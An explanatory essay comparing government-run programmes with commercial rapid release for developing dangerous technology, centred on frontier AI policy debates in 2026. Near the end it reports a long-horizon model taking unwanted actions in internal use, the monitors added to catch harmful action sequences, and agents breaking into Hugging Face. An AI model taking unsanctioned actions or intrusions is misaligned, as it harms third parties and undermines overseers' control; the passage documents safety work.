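# State programmes and commercial rapid iteration in the development of dangerous technology

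## What a state programme and a commercial release cycle are

A state programme is a project in which a government sets the goal, pays for the work and decides whether it goes ahead, regardless of who employs the staff. Commercial rapid iteration is development by private firms that release versions quickly, learn from use and failure, and revise. Both have produced dangerous technology. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and put the first people into orbit. Private firms develop most airliners and medicines, usually under government inspection, and they also develop frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models of the day.

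Most projects mix the two forms. A government may own a laboratory and hire a university to run it, and a company may own a power station but need a public licence to operate it. Governments have dealt with such mixtures in nuclear and aviation policy for decades. For AI, the choice between the two forms became practical in 2026, when the US government intervened in the release of commercial models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

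### Six questions

One form of project differs from another in who owns it, who pays for it, who sets the specification (the list of things the product must do), who decides whether to proceed from one stage to the next, who inspects it, and who learns of a failure.

In a pure state programme, the answer to all six questions is the government. An agency owns the site, the equipment and the result, and the treasury pays for them out of taxes. Officials write the specification. A minister or president decides whether to build, test and use the product, and can cancel it for reasons unrelated to sales. The inspectors work for the same government, sometimes for the same agency. Accidents are reported up the chain of command, and if the project is secret, nobody outside it may learn of them for decades.

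In the pure commercial form, shareholders own the project, and investors fund it until customers pay for it. Managers choose the release date and set the specification by guessing what people will buy, and they correct the guess after each release. The firm's own engineers test the product. Users are often the first outsiders to encounter a fault, and the firm learns of it through complaints, crash reports and usage logs. Everyone else relies on what the firm or its users choose to publish.

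The list leaves out who employs the workers because a government can fully control a project even when private companies employ them. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye writes that private companies were integral to enriching uranium for the atomic bomb and to developing the lunar module, but the US government planned, scheduled and coordinated both efforts and seldom used off-the-shelf components.

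A law or an order can change the answer to one question without changing the others. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly changes who learns of a failure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act requires developers of advanced AI to publish their governance frameworks and transparency reports, creates channels for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The developers still own, fund, specify and release their models. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

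Federal officials intervened at a different point, the decision to proceed. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, the US government asked it to limit a preview to "trusted partners" so that officials had time to assess the model's capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this request with an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. Ownership and funding stayed private in both cases.

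### The forms in between

The table lists the arrangements from most public to most private. Its entries describe the typical case, and individual contracts and licences vary.

| Form | Owns and pays | Sets the specification | Decides to proceed | Inspects | Learns first of a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | State | Agency | Agency | Agency or another public body | Agency | National Energy Technology Laboratory |
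| Contractor-operated laboratory | State | Agency, with the laboratory's scientists | Agency | Agency | Contractor, then agency | Los Alamos |
| Cost-plus contract | State pays and usually owns the product | Agency, with changes along the way | Agency | Agency | Contractor, then agency | Grumman's lunar module for Apollo |
| Fixed-price contract paid by milestone | Firm often owns the product; state pays for results | Agency sets requirements, firm chooses the design | Agency, as it accepts each milestone | Agency | Firm, then agency | SpaceX's Crew Dragon for NASA |
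| Licensed private operator | Firm | Firm, within public rules | Regulator, then firm | Regulator | Firm, which must report | A US nuclear power station |
| Firm under delegated certification | Firm | Firm, within public standards | Regulator, relying on findings by the firm's staff | Firm's staff on the regulator's behalf | Firm, then regulator | Boeing's airliners |
| Unlicensed firm | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm, and anyone it invites | Firm and its users | OpenAI's first ChatGPT, 2022 |

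A laboratory run by a contractor can still belong to the state. The US Department of Energy oversees seventeen national laboratories. It staffs one itself, and universities, companies and partnerships between them run the other sixteen under contract. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943 under the University of California, and the company Triad National Security has run it since 2018. In the 2023 fiscal year the laboratory had about 11,600 employees and a budget of about $4 billion. Its employees work for the contractor, but the government owns the site and sets the mission. The department has changed the operator twice this century.

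Licensing and delegated certification both require a public authority's approval before a firm can enter the market. Licensing legally forbids an activity until the authority has approved it. A US nuclear power station, for example, needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which posts its own inspectors at the plant. Under delegated certification, the regulator still issues the approval but lets the manufacturer's staff check compliance on its behalf, so the engineer who signs that a part meets the standard is paid by the company that wants it approved. The Federal Aviation Administration delegates checks to Boeing in this way.

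Some projects combine several rows. Laye's proposal for AI is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US partnership with drug companies that sped up the development, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. The government would set definitions, goals and tests, coordinate computing power, provide security and fund a few ambitious projects, while private laboratories kept building the models.

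### Who carries the risk in a contract

A government can buy the same rocket from the same company under a cost-plus or a fixed-price contract. If the work costs more than expected, the government pays the excess under a cost-plus contract, while the company pays it under a fixed-price one.

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed price, so each extra dollar the contractor spends reduces its profit by a dollar. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses allowable costs and adds a set fee, which stays the same if costs rise. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million, with $10 million for the contractor on top, but it ends up costing $150 million. At a fixed price of $110 million, the contractor loses $40 million. Under cost-plus-fixed-fee, if the agency approves the extra spending, the government pays $160 million and the contractor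 still earns $10 million.

Under an incentive contract, the buyer and the contractor share the risk of overruns. They agree on a target cost, a target profit, a ceiling price and a formula for dividing any overrun. If the contractor in the example bears half of any overrun and the ceiling is $130 million, a final cost of $120 million leaves it with no profit. At a final cost of $150 million, the buyer pays only the $130 million ceiling and the contractor loses $20 million.

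US purchasing rules strongly favour fixed prices. The *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, makes them the default and allows cost reimbursement only where an agency cannot define its requirements well enough, or estimate the cost accurately enough, for a fixed price. It bans fees set as a percentage of cost, under which the contractor in the example would have earned more by overspending. An executive order of April 30, 2026 also requires the head of an agency to approve most large contracts that are not fixed-price, starting at $100 million at the Department of Defense and $35 million at NASA. Research and development contracts are exempt, so a government that wanted to build something for the first time could still use a cost-plus contract without that approval.

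The exemption makes sense because a fixed price needs a stable specification. Under cost-plus, an agency that does not yet know what it needs can change course and pay for the change, but the contractor has little reason to economise. A fixed price gives the contractor that reason, but also tempts it to economise on testing. One way to address this is to pay by milestone, with part of the price due each time the firm passes a named test. The firm then bears the cost of a failed attempt and has to try again before it is paid.

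All of these terms divide financial risk between the two parties to a contract. The price formula does not protect people who live under the flight path, who did not sign the contract.

### What makes a technology high-stakes

Those people are the reason to treat some technologies separately. Here, a technology is high-stakes to the extent that it can harm outsiders, the harm may be impossible to recover from, and the technology is valuable to rivals or thieves.

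Outsiders are people who did not build the product, buy it or agree to its risks. A family living downwind of a reactor has not accepted the danger in the way a test pilot has. Commercial feedback is weak on harm to outsiders because they are not customers and cannot stop buying the product. An irrecoverable failure is one that cannot be corrected, or cannot be corrected in time to matter. Developers can learn from a failure only if they get another attempt, and a contagious virus that has escaped cannot be withdrawn like a faulty software update. Openness is riskier when the technology is valuable to rivals or thieves. Publishing the cause of a bridge collapse helps engineers make other bridges safer, but publishing a bomb design also helps other people build bombs.

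Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions. Launching an uncrewed rocket over open sea mostly puts its owner's money at risk, though the rocket's guidance system would interest a foreign army. A new medicine can cause permanent injury, but mainly to the people who take it.

AI plausibly meets each condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he knows the systems well but also profits from their reputation for power. The likelihood of these harms is disputed, as is how far they could be reversed. Theft is easier to judge, because a trained model is a set of files and its owner cannot recall a stolen copy. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability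 of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. If he is right, the form of development partly determines the danger.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer system that works out from its inputs what output to produce, such as text, an image or an instruction to another program. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it broadly, as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and draws inferences in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Pre-training is the long first stage, and later stages shape the model's behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them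 has the model.

A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, whether or not it hands over the weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major models that four companies released that month. All eight have closed weights, so customers send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. In a staged release, a developer opens the model to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Access can also differ by customer. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only customers who qualify through the company's verification programmes or its enterprise security product can use it. AI developers use the term "iterative deployment" for their version of commercial rapid iteration, in which they release successively stronger models so that flaws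 show while the stakes are lower.

Internal use is a developer's use of a model in its own training, testing and research, before or without public release. It matters more for AI than for most products because an unreleased model can write the code for its successor. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal through a long series of steps, such as running programs or searching the web, without a person approving each one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary. Laye's definition covers most cognitive tasks and excludes physical ones.

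AI developers decide whether to proceed at least three times: at training, at internal use and at release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law that would require developers to assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would let regulators block any of the three steps.

### Ownership and speed

Whether a state or a firm runs a project does not determine how fast it moves. In April 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, found that plutonium would detonate too early in the weapon they had planned. They switched to a different design and tested it fifteen months later.

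Private firms can likewise move fast or slowly, and in 2026 the same firms did both. In *The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI dates three new model families to April, July and early September. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that year by November 18, twelve of them in the last six weeks. The count includes small, cheap variants, so it overstates the number of real advances. Yet in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

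A private company can choose to slow down without an incident forcing it, as Anthropic did, but its shareholders bear the cost. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though its CEO, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90. *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report published by Global News, treats the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

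### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

Private companies develop AI. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and Alibaba is among the leading Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November. The Chinese state's role is harder to establish from outside. Laye wrote in 2025 that Beijing directly oversees research, but Alibaba sells its newest model at a published price, much as its American competitors do.

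Of the forms in the table, the American developers most resemble the unlicensed firm, though public authorities intervene in some releases and the law requires some reporting. Outside inspection still depends largely on the developers' consent. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR published its finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

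## The case for a state programme

Supporters of a state programme for AI argue that private firms can start the work but cannot safely finish it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after AGI, and predicts that the US government will take charge before superintelligence arrives. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will have merged more or less voluntarily, Congress will be paying trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure site.

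A state programme could be run through contractors, so the researchers would not have to become civil servants. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud-computing companies.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress on relations with China, made a similar proposal. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations that year, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Commission stressed partnership with companies but gave no investment plan.

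### Theft of the weights

Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect the weights of a superintelligent model from an intelligence service that makes them its top target. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards at the data centres. He thinks security alone justifies a government project.

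The most detailed evidence comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the company Gladstone AI. Over twelve months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. In an earlier investigation, laboratory insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading model weights. One researcher said colleagues had a running joke that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab".

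Public cases confirm that the companies are targets. A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. The more serious claim, that thieves regularly take the weights, rests on unnamed insiders, some of whom spoke out because they were unhappy with their employers' security. Harris and Harris add that most laboratories have since improved their defences somewhat, but not enough to stop a determined state.

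A state programme would still face part of the security problem. American data centres use Chinese components, some of which an attacker could turn into listening devices, and replacing those suppliers would take years. A rival can also copy a model's capabilities without stealing its weights, by asking it large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A government could prevent such extraction by keeping its best model away from the public, but the public would then lose the benefits of using it.

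### Competitors that cannot afford to stop

Suppose safety tests on a new model are ambiguous, and its developer considers delaying the next training run by three months. If the firm waits alone, its competitors carry on, and it may lose its customers without making anyone safer. Aschenbrenner argues that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead" on safety, whereas a single project could decide to do so on its own. He accepts that regulation might work if AI advanced slowly, but doubts it could keep up with a year in which the situation changed every week.

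A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a similar explanation for weak security, but called it a guess about the motives of the company's leaders. The researcher thought the leaders know that China can get past the company's security. Tightening it might make them lose the race to AGI, while leaving it lax would bring at most a light penalty from the government.

Events in 2026 support the argument only in part. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that competing firms can stop. But the wait Anthropic settled on before using new models in its own research was much shorter than its chief executive had recommended, roughly as the theory predicts.

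Merging the American laboratories would end their rivalry with each other but not with China. Harris and Harris want their national project to weigh research on control against "an imperative for speed", and the Commission explicitly asked for a race. Officials who believed they were a few months ahead of Beijing might find a three-month delay as hard to accept as any company would.

### Command of a military technology

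Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If so, whoever runs the company that builds it would hold military power, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He calls his reasoning Burkean, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, because it relies on courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained armed governments for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He appears to mean OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and took him back within days.

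Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

He was speaking during a dispute that tested the principle. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The Act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On Aschenbrenner's principle, a company should not overrule an elected government on a military question. To anyone who feared those uses, Anthropic's refusal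 was a safeguard that a state programme would have removed.

The argument therefore depends on which part of the government is in command. Aschenbrenner praises a system of courts and legislatures, not a defence secretary acting alone. He concedes in a footnote that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of a new project. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the system unchecked.

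### Power, land and chips

Large AI models need large data centres, and the best sites need more electricity than many local grids can spare. Harris and Harris warned in April 2025 that the United States might have to start building a secure one-gigawatt data centre within months. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Aschenbrenner imagines a trillion-dollar cluster of chips that the government would have to defend against sabotage or attack.

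As a benchmark for spending, Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, use the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, which each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. They see energy as a harder constraint than money. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and each year it adds five times as much electricity generation as the United States does.

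A state's main advantage is its legal powers. It can take land, overrule local objections to a power line, give one buyer priority for chips, and post soldiers to guard a site. Money is the weakest part of this argument, because private investors can also pay for very large projects. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed about 38 percent of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, although other economists dispute the figure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others have even committed more than $2.4 billion to a government programme, the Genesis Mission, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026). President Trump launched the programme in November 2025, and it joins the Energy Department's laboratories with companies and universities to apply AI to science, energy and national security.

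### Winning a race or restraining profit

Writers on the left reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave to oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats those thresholds as permission to cause any lesser harm, which is a hostile reading of a rule about when to block a release.

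Some readers took the column for a call to bail the companies out. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing, that this was a "sovereignty question", and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. It is also doubtful that the Act could be used this way, since Rozenshtein finds it ambiguous even on whether the government can make Anthropic supply its product, which is a smaller step than taking ownership of the company.

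Others on the left base their case on ownership. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that the public built AI, because the models learned from humanity's collective work, and that if the government bails out the companies after a crash, the public should own them. He was defending Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half the shares in the largest AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait for investors to turn away before nationalizing the companies, and would then align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profit.

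Libertarians object to state control whatever its motive. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argues that Washington ends up with shares, board seats and vetoes whether the right justifies control as security or the left justifies it as democracy. That is fair about the legal instruments, but it overlooks what the managers would do with them on the first day.

A project meant to beat China would hide its results, hire for speed, serve the military first and treat a long safety review as a delay. A project meant to restrain profit would have little reason for a secret site. It could publish its methods, sell access cheaply, and withhold even a safe product if it would put people out of work. Supporters of the two aims could form a majority in Congress for nationalisation and then find that they agreed on nothing else. Ackerman's proposal contains this conflict. He objects to the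 industry's place within the security state, yet he would use the same law that Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic's limits on military use.

Some socialists reject nationalisation altogether. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that changing the owner does not change this purpose.

### Apollo, Warp Speed and Detroit

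Several writers want the state to lead but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, prefer Apollo, which was public and civilian-led. The bomb had a single use, while AGI would be valuable in countless fields, so they expect the country that applies it most widely to win. They also worry about public trust, citing nuclear power. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons and radiation turned the public against it.

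Their programme would pay for AI education, advisers to help small businesses adopt the technology, research into designs that companies neglect, shared national data, safety research and new power stations. It would answer the argument from scale but mostly set aside the argument from theft, because Chessen and Martell think attempts to keep knowledge of AGI secret will probably fail. They would still protect the trained models. They hope a peaceful framing would calm relations with China, but Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, so the name alone would not reassure Beijing.

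Laye's Operation Warp Speed plan would give the state a smaller role, since private laboratories would still build the models. In the Washington Examiner, Laye draws on a workshop at which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, questioned six professional forecasters and five policy experts about a system able to compress ten years of AI research into one. Many doubted that a government could manage such a project directly, because the talent and leadership are already in private companies, but they saw a clear role for it as a security partner. Laye is certain that his plan would produce the system within a year, but he offers no calculation to support this. Operation Warp Speed's vaccine makers also had an easier target, since a trial could show whether a vaccine worked, while Laye himself complains that nobody agrees on what powerful AI means.

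An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal cites the example of 1940, when President Roosevelt armed the Allies through partnership with private manufacturers rather than nationalising Detroit's factories. All three alternatives leave more of the work in private hands, or more of it in public view, than the wartime bomb project did. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, object that AI firms invoke the Manhattan Project and Apollo to win unconditional government support and to make any restraint look unpatriotic.

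### Whether a government project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a prediction that a state project will come whether or not anyone wants it. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when the United States went from dismissing COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of the country's annual output. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in a laboratory, to prompt a similarly rapid response.

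Critics answer that military importance has rarely led to state control of a whole industry. Missiles depend on electricity, steel and computing, and the US government buys all three. It keeps its secrets by guarding the last steps of production. Anyone may study jet engines, but only a few engineers with security clearances know how to build a B-2 bomber. If a general AI model is a raw input like electricity, which an army must combine with its own data, tools and plans to make it useful in war, then the government can guard the combined system and leave the model to private companies.

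Supporters of a state programme reply that a sufficiently capable model could carry out the last steps itself. Someone who stole electricity would still need engineers to build a bomber, but a stolen superintelligent model could do the engineers' work. Anthropic's paired models, Fable and Mythos, give this some support, since only their safeguards separate the civilian product from the dangerous one. However, officials in 2026 controlled the last step in practice without owning Anthropic or OpenAI, by limiting who could use the companies' new models.

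Whether Aschenbrenner's forecast proves right also depends on what counts as a government project. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize their AI companies. He argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and security vetoes, and that by this definition it is already under way. Aschenbrenner's phrase "in one form or another" would cover all of these, but a claim that loose does not support his more specific forecast of a merged laboratory and guarded site, which has until 2028 to come true. In December 2026 the companies remain separate and private, and even Trump's circle has disagreed about public stakes in them. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned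 against nationalisation while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes.

### Whether officials could run one

Aschenbrenner argues for a state programme but also supplies much of the evidence against one. After Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the government formed a committee, which made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000. In 1941 the committee ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was feasible. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official sluggishness delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy again, and is not confident that it would handle the safety decisions well.

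Politics could also damage a state programme. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that centralised control breeds favouritism and protects established firms from newcomers. Trump announced the Genesis Mission money at an event where he also gave national science and technology medals to six technology executives. All six had given money to Trump or to Republican causes, according to CNBC, as cited by Mother Jones. This does not prove that the donations bought anything, but it suggests how a president might choose the contractors for a project worth trillions.

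Supporters reply that leaving superintelligence to startups would be worse, because it is closer to "praying for the best" than people recognise. They also argue that the government can bring in the skill through contracts. If the existing research teams do the work, officials need to know enough to set the goal and judge the results, but not enough to train a model themselves. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start early so that officials have a couple of years to learn.

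Contracting works only if researchers join the project, and strict security measures make that less likely. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and they treat family and financial ties to China as a serious risk. Vetting strict enough to satisfy them could exclude many of the people the project needs. Others might refuse to work under constant surveillance when they could work without it at a private laboratory abroad.

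## The case for firms that release early and often

Supporters of commercial rapid iteration doubt that anyone can predict where a new technology will go wrong. Officials who write specifications and engineers who design tests can guard only against failures they have thought of, and users do things that neither group expected. If so, a firm that releases an early version, watches what happens and fixes the problems may produce a safer product than an agency that tries to settle everything before first use.

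### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two ways of managing risk. Under trial and error, people accept small dangers and use what they learn to avoid large ones. Under trial without error, nobody may introduce a technology until its developer has solved the problems it will cause. This resembles the strict form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a product. "Permissionless innovation" reverses the burden, so anyone may try a new product unless someone can show that it does serious harm.

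Forbidding a trial can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people a year, and two more years of testing would reveal a side effect that would otherwise kill 300. The extra testing saves those 300 people, but 2,000 others die during the delay. Few people blame the regulator for the 2,000 deaths because these patients die of an illness they already had, whereas doctors could have identified the 300 killed by the side effect.

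Bans can also replace a familiar danger with an unfamiliar one. According to Contemporary Thinkers, an online guide to political writers, Wildavsky warned that banning slightly toxic chemicals with long records of use might push manufacturers towards less understood substitutes. He also held that "wealthier is healthier", because richer people can afford better food, housing and medical care. A costly rule can therefore kill people by making them poorer. CEI's *Risks in the Modern World* summarises his test as requiring a safety rule to save more people than it kills.

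Wildavsky called the attempt to predict and prevent dangers anticipation. *Carrying the Fire*, a personal essay on his work, quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind", which could also describe a state programme. He usually preferred resilience, the capacity to recover from unforeseen harm, but he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large harms, as Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* notes. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

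Four days after the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania broke down, Wildavsky (1979) wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error*, denying that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The accident killed nobody at the time, and the industry could study it and try again. Wildavsky was much closer to his opponents on failures that allow no second attempt.

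### Small steps that people can reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later it knows the effects, but control "has become costly and slow". A city could have banned cars in 1900 with little trouble, but few people then could have foreseen smog and suburbs. By 1980 both were familiar, but millions of people had chosen homes and jobs that they could reach only by car.

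*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that more research before release does not remove the dilemma, because many effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale. Users then make it harder to go back. According to Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), they quickly make new tools part of their lives and expect better ones, while governments have become worse at adapting.

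Collingridge concluded that societies should prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to find and undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace this to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows as people expose their errors. Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs and keeping alternatives available. For example, a utility that builds twenty small power plants one after another can correct a design fault after the first, while a utility that builds one giant plant may find the fault only after spending the whole budget.

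In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge used this reasoning to explain what had gone wrong with nuclear power, the US space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and large irrigation schemes in developing countries. These projects, which governments had backed heavily, took years to build, came in very large units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. Those features could make them cheap to run, but also made mistakes slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge also blamed closed dealings between policymakers and large firms, which kept critics out until the money had been spent.

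Collingridge's work gives private AI developers only partial support. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, so the release is highly reversible. But the data centres behind it are large, costly, specialised and slow to build, whoever owns them. He also counted competition as an obstacle to correction, because rivals may all try to perfect one design and stop looking for alternatives. He wanted affected groups to share power over each step, "each having a veto", but a firm that decides alone to release a product gives them no veto. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected.

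### Competition as a way of finding things out

Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian school economists made the argument for leaving these trials to a market. Nobody knows at the start which design will work or what people will want. In a market, several firms make different guesses with their investors' money, customers choose among the results, and the firms that guessed badly change course or close. An agency running a single project makes one guess, and its officials have to admit a public mistake to abandon it.

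OpenAI's product choices in 2026 show how the process works inside one firm. It shut down its video generation product and concentrated on a personal assistant and on AI that solves hard problems for businesses. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company could not develop the technology further without seeing how people used it in their work. He also said that it lacked the computing power to pursue everything, so customers' preferences were only part of the reason for these choices.

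Customers' choices reveal little about harm to outsiders, so the AI developers must also argue that they learn from releasing their models how to make them safe.

### One release cycle

The developer's staff first test a model internally by trying to make it misbehave. The developer then releases the model in stages, monitoring it and correcting faults at each stage before admitting more users. If the developer cannot correct a fault, it withdraws the model or never releases it.

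*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one pass through the early stages. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it. Engineers turned the observed failures into new tests. They also found that the model got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. Because a harmful sequence of actions can be made up of steps that each look harmless, they added a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the work and alert the user.

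OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The episode fits Wildavsky's argument, since use exposed faults that foresight had missed. But customers were not involved, and a government laboratory with a few hundred staff could run the same cycle, so the episode is better evidence for staged access than for commercial release. OpenAI also judged its own repairs, and it published the account the same month its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In November it began admitting outside assessors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

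OpenAI took the last step of the cycle in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of an advanced model after its own researchers raised concerns, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). The next day, at its annual developer conference, it launched a range of personal agents and an upgrade to a less advanced model. Having other products to sell presumably made the decision easier than it would have been for a startup with a single model.

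### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

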